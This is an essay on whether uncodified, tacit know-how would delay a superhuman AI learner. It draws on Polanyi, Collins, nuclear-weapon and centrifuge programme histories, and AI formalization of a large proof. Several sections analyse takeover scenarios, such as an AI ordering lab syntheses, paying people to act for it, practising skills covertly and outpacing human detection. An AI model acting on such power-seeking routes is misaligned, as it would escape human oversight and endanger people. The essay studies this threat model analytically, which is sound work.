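# Tacit knowledge and superhuman AI: how long uncodified know-how would hold back a faster learner

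## The dispute: a lasting barrier or a short delay

Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has put into words, drawings or code, and that perhaps nobody could. Codified knowledge is recorded in manuals, patents, papers and databases, so anyone with access can copy it without meeting the person who first had it. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell".

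Tacit knowledge matters to the debate over AI because today's systems learned most of what they know from recorded material. A system that had read every document in the world would still lack whatever people never wrote down, which may be a great deal in factories, laboratories and armies. Some writers, called optimists in this dispute, infer that tacit knowledge will limit the power of even a very intelligent AI for decades. Others, called pessimists, think it would delay such an AI by only weeks or months. The test case is a hypothetical superhuman learner, an AI system that learns any skill from less experience than the best people need and can run many copies of itself.

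### Knowing without being able to tell

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a quite wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. In Polanyi's account, the rider attends to the road and relies on many small muscle movements, which he knows only by their result, the bicycle staying upright. If he fixes his attention on the movements themselves, he can no longer ride. Recognizing a face works the same way. Almost any description of a man fits millions of others, yet his friends pick him out at a glance. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others.

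Two concessions in the same paper matter more for AI than the famous formula. Polanyi allowed that someone who studied the cyclist's motions might find out how he balances, even though the cyclist cannot explain it. He also allowed that people teach such skills all the time. The teacher's instructions are incomplete, and the pupil keeps trying until he has "discovered for himself" what the teacher could not say. Tacit knowledge can therefore be learned through practice and examples, even though it lies outside text. Face-recognition software, for example, learned from labelled photographs; no programmer wrote down the rules for telling faces apart. The open questions are how much practice a given skill takes, how long the practice lasts, and whose cooperation it needs.

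Polanyi knew industry first-hand, having co-owned several patents and contributed to the one for the krypton lamp, according to Beira's *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (2026). *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on Paul A. David's work to describe a larger industrial example, the electrification of factories. Factory owners could buy electric equipment, but for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, the dynamo brought little gain in productivity. The gains came when firms rebuilt their plants around the production line, with new layouts, new ways of controlling the process, more freedom for workers, and different hiring and training. Industries had to work out these changes by experiment.

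People already know how to ride a bicycle, but in 1890 nobody yet knew how to run an electric factory well. An expert for hire can demonstrate a skill he has even if he cannot describe it, but in 1890 no expert had this one. Arguments about AI and tacit knowledge often confuse know-how that people have not put into words with know-how that nobody has yet, and the two take different amounts of time to acquire.

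### The case for a lasting barrier

The question matters because some people claim that a superintelligent AI could gain enough power to overcome the rest of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing advocates of that view, defend it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reviewed the book in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He divided the argument into three steps: people will build AI of superhuman intelligence, the AI will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure that it uses that power well. Lee takes the first step seriously and agrees that designers cannot make AI models follow instructions predictably, but he thinks the second step is the weak one. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the related complaint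 that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which treats understanding and acting as a single ability. Tacit knowledge is a large part of the difference between understanding and acting.

Lee argues against the book from one of its own premises. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers grow AI models rather than craft them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict the details of the result. Lee replies that living organisms also grow, so there is little reason to think a clever designer could assemble them like children's building blocks. In Lee's view, such systems are too complex for any mind to predict fully, so the designer must run experiments, which are slow and can go wrong.

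His other argument, made in the discussion under an earlier article on Understanding AI, is that no single database holds what an AI would need for many tasks. The information is scattered across an organization or an industry "in little bits and pieces", and some of it is knowledge that a worker "couldn't verbalize if they wanted to". An AI could ask people for help, but it would not gather the pieces much faster than a person would. If employees of one company all began to receive "weirdly specific questions from a stranger", the company would probably notice and tell them to stop answering.

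Narayanan and Kapoor also place the obstacle inside organizations. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that much of an organization's knowledge is tacit and that an AI cannot pick it up passively. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, includes in this knowledge the details of "how we do things here". Developers must therefore try a product in real work, watch where it fails and improve it, sector by sector and, for harder tasks, perhaps firm by firm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Narayanan summarizes the point in his slides, *AI Normal Technology*: "Learning from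 the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." On this view, AI can learn by doing only as fast as people adopt it. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI could not get past such limits by improving its own design, because many of them lie outside the AI system.

Their forecast of decades may not apply to a superhuman learner. The forty years of electrification measure how long the gains took to appear in productivity statistics, across thousands of firms with their own reasons to wait. A learner that sought power for itself would need only some working plants, however long the average plant took. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and write of what might follow the advanced AI they describe: "We do not know." They have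 therefore not estimated the delay for a superhuman learner. But their mechanism does apply to such a learner, which would have to acquire local know-how afresh at each site.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacks the belief that intelligence alone solves problems, which he calls "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, he quotes a scenario from believers in a sudden takeoff, in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's unused computing power within hours and solves protein folding in a few more. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories that synthesize peptides, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly answers that nobody can learn how a cell ages by reading everything in print about cells. Experiments on living things take years, months or at least days, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.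 In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He has no doubt that AI would speed up science, but he denies that the results would be instant.

Kelly's examples are cancer, ageing and fusion, all problems that nobody has solved. They show that new science takes at least as long as its slowest necessary experiment. They are much weaker evidence about skills that thousands of people already practise, and an AI seeking power might gain a lot of it using those skills.

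*Limits to Learning*, an essay addressed to AI researchers, also argues that an AI could not learn to take over the world in secret. According to the essay, anyone new to a task, however intelligent, fails before succeeding, because the failures provide the necessary data. Nobody has experience of taking over the world, so an AI would have to gather the data by "trying and conspicuously failing". If that is right, people would see the failures and be warned during the delay. The argument is weaker for the component skills, because an AI could practise running a chemical plant or a machine shop openly, with a customer's permission, and fail without alarming anybody.

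### The case for a short delay

According to Lee, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to transform control of the physical world over months rather than decades. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and so be able to design new forms of life. They consider the design language of biology the hard part and the tools for making things the easier part. The week covers understanding and design, but growing the organism and finding out whether it works would take more time.

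Forecasts of this kind draw on four independent claims: that a superhuman learner would need fewer trials than people do, run many trials at once, copy whatever it learned, and hire or persuade human experts. Readers who disagreed with Lee made versions of all four claims in the discussion on Understanding AI.

Yudkowsky made the most extreme version of the claim about fewer trials in 2008, in a remark quoted by another reader of Understanding AI. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He added that it might not be the leading hypothesis, which matters because considering a hypothesis is far from knowing that it is true, and further still from building anything with it. A more modest argument starts from skyscrapers. Engineers design them using past data and simulation, and new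 designs work the first time, so a better mind should be able to do the same in other fields. Lee's side replies that a simulation of a rocket launch rests on simplifying assumptions, that only a launch can show whether they were the right ones, and that a supplier may have given the wrong specifications for a part. Lee accepts that more computing power would mean fewer physical tests, but the two sides disagree about how many would remain.

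In the pessimists' view, the AI could still need some tests, as long as they were few and quick enough for it to outpace the people who might stop it. Running tests in parallel would help. Lee sees "limited room" for AI to speed up the building and testing of hardware, however fast it produces designs.

A machine differs most from an apprentice in that its skill can be copied. Every human welder starts from nothing, and a master's skill dies with him. An AI system's skill is stored as numbers that a computer can duplicate, so all the copies could have on Tuesday what one of them learned on Monday. One of Lee's readers imagines millions of copies dividing up a task and working around the clock. The newsletter Wyclif's Dust casts doubt on this, arguing that nobody knows much about how tacit knowledge carries over between settings. For example, the feel for the job that makes a good town planner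 in Leeds might not serve in Bristol, in which case the copies would arrive with most of the skill but still have something to learn.

Finally, an AI could use skills it lacks by "paying or persuading people to be its hands". The scenario that Kelly ridicules already depends on this, since the peptide laboratories employ chemists who know how to run a synthesis, and the AI needs only their address and some money. Lee doubts that persuasion would work, because people listen to those they trust and prefer to meet them in person, while an AI starts with no friends and no physical presence. His doubt applies less to payment, because laboratories fill orders for strangers every day.

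An invented example shows how the claims fit together. Suppose a human team masters a process in 200 trials, one a day. A learner that needs only 50 trials finishes in 50 days. If it has ten sets of equipment and can plan each batch of ten trials from the results of the previous batch, it finishes in five rounds, or five days. If every trial has to wait for the result of the previous one, the extra equipment saves nothing and the learner still needs 50 days. If one trial takes three months, as a slow biological test might, even five rounds take fifteen months, and faster thinking does not shorten the trials. Employing an experienced person might halve the number of trials needed from the start. Copying instead affects how long the second plant takes once the first one works.

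### Bypassing a skill and waiting for it

Both sides accept that there would be some delay, but they disagree about how long it would last and whether anyone could use the time. Kelly writes of experiments taking days, months or years, and Narayanan and Kapoor of change across the economy taking decades. One of Lee's sharpest critics says it is obviously true that changing the physical world takes longer than running a calculation. He supposes that an AI might have to spend a few years manoeuvring people into political office, but asks "so what?", because he thinks a danger ten years away is still a danger.

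The dispute also involves two questions that people tend to answer together: whether the AI needs a particular skill at all, and how long it would take to learn the skill if it did. A child who wants to ride a bicycle to school must learn to balance, which may take a week. On a tricycle she can leave tomorrow, because the third wheel removes the need to balance. Kelly, making a different point, gives the example of the inventors of the aeroplane, who bolted propellers to a fixed wing and never mastered flapping wings. They still had to learn to build and fly aeroplanes, and bypassing one skill commonly requires learning others in this way.

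Each side can go wrong by not keeping these questions separate. An optimist may show that a craft takes ten years to learn and conclude that AI must wait ten years, without asking whether another route avoids the craft. A pessimist may answer every obstacle with "it would find another way" and ignore what that way requires and how long it takes. When Lee's critic says it is irrelevant whether a superintelligence would use nanotechnology or some other method, he is arguing for a bypass without addressing delay.

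What AI could not do a few years ago is also a poor basis for argument. By December 2026 AI agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 judgement that its effect on real software engineering "appears to be modest" describes an earlier stage. However, trials in software and mathematics take few resources and a computer can often check the result, so success there does not show how fast AI would learn on a factory floor. A more relevant test is ASI-Bench, which the newsletter Turing Post describes as a set of sixty research projects across eleven sciences. Some versions gave AI systems the full procedure, others only the name of the method, and others only the goal and the data. Scores dropped steeply without the written procedure.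 That fits the optimists' picture of a learner that relies on codified steps. But a missing procedure is not always a tacit one, and the result describes present systems, which are not superhuman learners.

An estimate of the delay can begin with how long newcomers took to recreate know-how that documents had left out. Those times depend on whether people have merely never explained the know-how, hold it in their bodies, or share it as members of a society (the sociologist Harry Collins's division), and on how much of it only a whole organization holds. Hired experts and recordings of their work would supply some of what is missing, and physical trials would have to supply the rest. The estimate therefore needs the number of trials, the share that must wait for earlier results, and the share that simulation can replace. It also needs the time to spread a learned skill to many machines and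 the chance of redesigning production to require less skill. The resulting delay, in weeks, years or decades, can then be compared with the time people would need to notice what was happening, decide what to do and act.

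## How long human newcomers took to recreate missing know-how

Nuclear weapons programmes are the best-documented cases of people trying to make something work without help from those who had done it before. These programmes had government money and priority, and some had excellent documents, but secrecy kept most of them away from experienced designers. Historians know roughly when each programme began and when it first succeeded, and the time between gives a rough baseline for how long humans take to recreate missing know-how.

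In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If some of the know-how exists only in people, a state whose designers had all retired or died would have to reinvent much of the technology, even if it still had every drawing. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American, on unclassified matters only. They compared these interviews with histories of the wartime American project and the programmes that followed it.

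### The designers' own estimates

The designers said that even a physicist from a related field took "five years to become useful", and that full training might take ten. In *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis also says that it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer. By one designer's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Newcomers worked beside senior designers, who criticized their proposals and reviewed every design before it went into production. One designer tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic".

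These people had a motive to stress experience. Many in the laboratories opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the ban looked more dangerous if only people who had taken part in tests could judge a design. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority who favoured a ban also did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have wanted to argue that their programs contained everything a designer needed.

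A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on highly refined weapons, in which small changes could ruin performance. A cruder design would tolerate more mistakes. The five years also probably include a lot of waiting, because full tests were rare and expensive. One designer thought perhaps one proposal in twenty was ever fully tested. A trainee could not gain experience faster than the laboratory ran tests, however quickly he learned from each.

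### Programmes that started with documents

MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for the programmes that had succeeded by the early 1990s. The table covers the programmes that carried out a test.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed stolen description |
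| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Veterans of the American project |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

The Soviet team had the best documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of one bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received the papers in the second half of 1945, and his team decided that copying the American bomb would be safer than relying on its own design. Copying it took four years. Khariton later said the information had not much reduced the experimental work, because his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The scientists were also amateurs at mass production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical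 engineer joined them as Khariton's deputy.

Britain had experienced people as well as information, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they helped compile a manual from memory, hoping it would spare Britain the long labour of the original project. They knew the bomb's parts and principle but much less about how to make the parts, and none of them had seen all of the laboratory's work. The British programme took five years, and the team spent the last year rushing to solve practical problems before the test. They had meant to copy the American bomb exactly but ended up changing the design.

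MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from these histories that newcomers can copy explicit knowledge but have to re-create tacit knowledge, unless they work for a long time beside people who already have it. They saw no reason in principle why re-creating it should be easier than creating it the first time. Dennis, who retells the Soviet and British cases, writes that tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew". MacKenzie and Spinardi also expected the results to differ, since each group fills the gaps in its own way. Even the Soviet copy differed slightly from the original.

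Planners who knew the theory but had never done the work greatly underestimated how many staff they would need. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, allowed for 43 people. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had taken on extra work in purifying plutonium. Britain's first plan for its atomic research establishment provided for fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Soviet officials asked Khariton why he wanted as many as 70 people, and he eventually needed many times that number. Anyone who estimates the delay from a textbook account of a task may also guess too low, because the account leaves out most of the practical problems.

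The Livermore laboratory in California comes closest to a controlled comparison. The American government founded it in September 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and few of its staff had designed a weapon. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had recorded, and an existing atomic industry could supply the material. Even so, both of Livermore's tests in the spring of 1953 failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing. A test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory's first success came in March 1955, thirty months after its founding.

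Livermore did not have to build reactors or factories, so its thirty months measure learning better than any of the national dates. However, its designers had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and their two failures in 1953 came from trying new designs, which Los Alamos might have failed with too. The thirty months therefore include time spent acquiring know-how that nobody had yet, and a Livermore team content to repeat an existing design might have succeeded sooner.

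### What else the dates include

The national dates are a much poorer measure of tacit knowledge because every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material, which took far more labour than designing the weapon. The workforce that built the American reactors at Hanford reached 45,000, about fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had to create an atomic industry during the same four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken if the material had been available from the start, and they expressly ruled out any conclusion of the form "It takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon."

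A poorer or less urgent programme can take longer over an easier task, so the fact that every later programme took longer than the first does not show that re-creation is as hard as invention. The Americans had more resources than any of their successors and were working in wartime. Other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff to the weapons programme, and France began amid political opposition at home. The task itself had become easier. Everyone knew after 1945 that a bomb was possible and which approaches had worked, so the Soviet team could pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

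First tests abroad also generally succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that this counts against a strong version of their view. If the missing know-how could come only from long practice with complete weapons, newcomers should have failed at first, as Livermore did. A likely explanation is that they learned by testing the parts. The material for a single bomb was so expensive that a programme had every reason to test everything else many times before risking it, and many of the national programmes' failures happened in workshops, where a failed trial cost little.

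Four countries followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did it in less than the seven years the Americans had needed. China took about nine years to reach its first atomic test, but only three more to reach a hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi inferred that tacit knowledge matters most for the first weapon. But by then China also had an atomic industry and an organization that had already solved a similar problem, so the short interval does not show whether tacit knowledge, industry or organization made the difference.

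Iraq is the main example of a country that had money and documents but failed to build a nuclear weapon. Its programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s and had not succeeded by 1991, although it had searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought much of its equipment from Western companies. Part of the delay came from an Israeli air raid in 1981, which disabled its reactor and forced it to take a harder route. MacKenzie and Spinardi also emphasize a shortage of skilled people. Dennis concludes from the wider record that missing tacit knowledge seldom stops a weapons programme outright, but makes early failures more frequent and adds cost and time. Dennis thinks governments could use the extra time to respond.

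### Small teams and shorter times

The history of the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for power stations or weapons, suggests a much shorter baseline. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp used the experience of twenty countries to argue that nearly any state could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Kemp had advised the State Department on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. For the study, he interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

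Kemp reports in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that groups of 10 to 20 engineers have built prototype centrifuges in one to two years. Of the twenty countries that acquired the technology, seventeen began with small, simple machines, and fourteen developed centrifuges good enough for weapons without foreign help.

Those fourteen countries had no teachers, so their engineers must have re-created whatever tacit knowledge the machines required. MacKenzie and Spinardi explain how newcomers acquire know-how that documents leave out, and Kemp's cases show that far fewer people can sometimes do it in much less time. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

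Part of the difference comes from what each study timed. The centrifuge figures stop at a prototype, an early stage of a programme, while the bomb figures run to a complete weapon and include the time taken to build the industry behind it. Centrifuge engineers could also run a machine, see it fail and try again, whereas a full nuclear test used up costly material. When a programme took place also matters. Kemp told MIT News that technology was once a real barrier but that it faded in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools overtook what centrifuges required. Dennis describes a similar change in biology. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction at first depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

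Experience with a related machine may have saved little time. Among the centrifuge programmes with reliable dates, those that had earlier worked on a different type developed the simple type only 0.3 months sooner on average. The margin of error is 11.8 months either way, so the experience could have saved or added about a year.

All twenty of Kemp's countries succeeded, so the fact that fourteen of them had no foreign help does not mean that a newcomer has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding alone. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. "States must know how to run a research and development program," he told MIT News. This knowledge is largely tacit, and the countries that succeeded may have had it before they started.

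### Forecasts of the time saved

In the 1960s the American Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how soon other countries could secretly build a small centrifuge plant and enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Union Carbide, a contractor to the Commission, forecast how much time prior know-how would save them. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives the forecasts. All figures are in years.

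| Type of country | 1960 forecast | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8, with outside help | Could not do it | 9, with advisers and imports |

According to the 1964 figures, knowing about American work would cut a highly industrial country's time from eight years to five and an intermediate country's from nine to seven. The country with more skill gains more from the same information. The forecasters thought information would be useless to a country with little industry without people and equipment to go with it.

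Over four years, the forecast for a highly industrial country working alone rose from five years to eight. That three-year increase was as long as the time American know-how would save, according to the second forecast. Meanwhile, Union Carbide had tried the work itself. It had warned in its 1960 report that nobody was known to have run even two centrifuges connected together. A company team of no more than 15 people then learned to make the machines and run a connected group of them. This took 15 months, according to the National Security Archive, which cites Kemp's research.

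Fifteen months is a quarter of the five years that the company had just forecast for an advanced country, but the team built a test installation, while the forecast ran to a working plant and its product. If the full forecast was right, most of the five years would have gone on building and running the plant after engineers had learned how. The team also had a head start that the forecast did not assume. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge while a prisoner, came to the University of Virginia in 1958 to reproduce the machine, and the company drew on the Soviet design. Fifteen months is therefore how long a skilled team took after an expert had brought the central idea in person.

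The comparison is looser for Pakistan. The 1964 forecast classed it among the countries with little industry, which were expected to need about nine years even with advisers, knowledge of American work and imported equipment. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from a plant in the Netherlands. Pakistan bought equipment abroad and set up a secret plant within a few years. But ordinary manufacturing had advanced for a decade by then, and setting up a plant comes well before enriching enough uranium for a weapon, so this outcome neither confirms nor refutes the nine-year estimate.

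### Applying the baseline to a faster learner

These dates provide a better upper bound than lower bound on how long it took to re-create the know-how. Within four years, people re-created whatever uncodified knowledge the Soviet bomb required, while also building an industry. Livermore took thirty months to master designs of its own, and small groups of engineers built centrifuge prototypes in one or two years. The programmes that succeeded give little support to the view that missing know-how would hold back a superhuman learner for decades. Iraq's failure after some fifteen years is better evidence for that view, although an air raid and weak institutions contributed to it as well as missing skills.

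A learner that needs fewer trials than people do could take less time than these programmes did. But their dates are weaker evidence for a forecast of weeks than they might seem, because the human programmes already did a great deal of work in parallel. By 1952 Britain had more than 1,000 people on the weapon alone, not counting industrial workers, and they still needed five years. Many copies of an AI would therefore have only the advantage that large staffs already had, unless the copies also learned more from each trial or wasted less time coordinating.

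The newcomers also brought skills that an AI might lack. Dennis points out that the builders of the first bomb drew on tacit knowledge from physics, chemistry and metalworking. Many American experimental physicists had built amateur radios when young, so they knew how to solder and find a fault in a circuit. Because they already practised related crafts, they had to learn only the missing part of the new one. An AI trained mainly on text and simulation might have to learn some of those related crafts too, so the time humans took could underestimate the time it would need.

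The time a faster learner would save depends mostly on how much of the original programme was spent learning and how much was spent building. Suppose people took four years, first learning and then building, and an AI learned ten times as fast but built no faster. The AI would need about three years and five weeks if people had spent one year learning and three building, but about sixteen months if they had spent three years learning and one building. The Soviet dates are compatible with either division.

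## Which kind of tacit knowledge is at stake

The weapons and centrifuge programmes show how long people took to recreate missing know-how, but a machine's time would also depend on why the know-how was missing. Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. The length of a cable that an engineer forgot to mention is relational, and one sentence could supply it. A welder's steady hand is somatic and takes practice. Knowing what customers in a particular town will accept is collective and takes acquaintance with the town. Collins's example of a mixture is riding a bicycle, in which balance is somatic and getting through traffic is collective.

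### Relational knowledge: a laser and a crystal

Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". It may go unsaid because someone is keeping it secret, or because an expert doesn't realize that a newcomer lacks it.

His best-known case is the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser that American laboratories had working by the early 1970s and British ones were trying to copy. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) used it to study how know-how passes between scientists. Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories involved, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of his work. Everyone who got a laser working had talked with people who had already done it, rather than relying on written sources alone.

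Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain one thing the documents left out. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, with a lead running to the top electrode. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench. That made the lead long, which gave it a high inductance (a tendency to oppose sudden changes in current), and the laser failed. Groups with working lasers kept the lead short by mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. Visitors copied the frame, sometimes without knowing why it mattered. Physicists only later described the difference in terms of inductance.

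*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if builders did not know the lead mattered, they had no knowledge of it, tacit or otherwise. An AI that interviewed those builders might have learned nothing about the lead, because they could not report what they had not noticed. It would have done better to examine a working laser. It might also have noticed that a circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, and worked out from textbook physics that the distance could matter.

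Replication took much longer in the sapphire case. Physicists at Moscow State University set a small sapphire cylinder vibrating and timed how long the vibration took to die away. The longer the crystal rings, the higher its quality factor, or Q. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that part of the skill was finding a support that absorbed no energy. Western groups could not reproduce the Russian ringing times until the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the original measurements.

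Collins attributes the delay only partly to missing tacit knowledge, and he also examines trust between the groups. An experimenter who fails to repeat a result cannot tell from that failure whether his technique is poor or the original claim is false, so he may stop trying. The twenty years are therefore just the time between two results, and a determined laboratory with a Russian colleague working alongside might have needed far less. Collins (2000), an earlier working paper on the case, suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would help others to repeat findings.

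Collins concludes that people can put relational knowledge into words, "at least a bit at a time". To learn it, a machine would need a fuller document, a willing informant or a look at working equipment. Collins and Thorne add that there is always more of it, because scientists trying new things keep developing habits that nobody has yet written down.

### A test on 15,000 pages of mathematics

One of the largest proofs in mathematics depended heavily on relational knowledge. It established the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic components from which all finite groups are made. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, found that more than 100 mathematicians worked on the proof for over thirty years and passed on their techniques largely in person.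 The printed proofs served as a kind of shorthand for arguments the specialists had already settled among themselves. As the number of specialists fell, the proof was at risk of the "uninvention" that MacKenzie and Spinardi had considered for nuclear weapons. The papers would survive, but nobody would know how to fit them together.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the whole proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote it in 24 days as about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. A mathematician reading an abbreviated proof can skip whatever colleagues take for granted, but the agents had to supply it. They also exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published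 record, the most substantial in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

This is strong evidence for Collins's verdict on relational knowledge, and for the pessimists. Agents took less than a month to make explicit what specialists had taught one another over decades, though they had human help. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) names 31 contributors, lists 715 papers and books, and describes a blueprint that the agents received at the start. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that a key claim in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem was false. Two living group theorists, Lyons and Solomon, collaborated on the repair, which used a theory that Solomon had published in 1976. Without them the repair might have taken longer.

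The agents could also use Lean to check whether a step was valid without building anything, whereas a laser builder has to assemble the parts and fire the laser. The 24 days are a fair guide to how fast AI can fill gaps in a rich written record when checking takes little effort, but not to how long it would take to find a bad lead in a laboratory, where each attempt uses equipment and hours of someone's time.

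### Somatic knowledge and skills without rules

Somatic knowledge stays tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. According to Polanyi's formula, a cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No cyclist can calculate this fast enough to avoid falling. Collins points out that a robot with much faster reactions might ride by the formula, and concludes that balancing is "not quite so tacit after all".

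Collins treats typing the same way. Skilled typists slow down if they think about the rules they first learned, but a machine that scanned a page and retyped it would have no such trouble. He attributes the slowing to how people work rather than to the task, so he thinks a machine could in principle acquire somatic knowledge.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* replies that a robot's success elsewhere cannot change what a human cyclist knows or how he knows it. That seems right about human knowledge. But a forecast of delay depends on whether a machine can do the job, so Collins is right, here, to focus on what machines can do.

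The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus offered a more serious challenge by denying that anyone could put skill into rules at all. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) explains that a skilled person's perception and surroundings keep changing each other, in a loop that fixed rules cannot capture. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. A manual of "if this, then that" instructions for his work would never be finished, because the best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones at that moment, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used, which depends on the previous angle of his wrist.

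The AI of the 1980s gave this view some support. Programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into "if–then" rules. These systems worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general method. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) recalls that Dreyfus had gone further and claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving rests on skills that nobody can spell out as instructions.

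His conclusion also assumes that a machine can do only what somebody has spelled out for it. Learning systems made that premise false. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. During training it produces an output, and a procedure measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions the network may perform well although nobody has written a rule for the skill. Lowney compares this with a martial-arts student who follows instructions for months before his body learns to put hip power into a punch. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies.

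Chess shows another way around Dreyfus's argument, since computers can beat grandmasters without thinking like them. Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because grandmasters take in the whole board while a program has to search a vast tree of moves. He may have been right about how grandmasters think, but *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) explains that faster computers had to search only a little further ahead, with a way of estimating the strength of a position, to beat any human.

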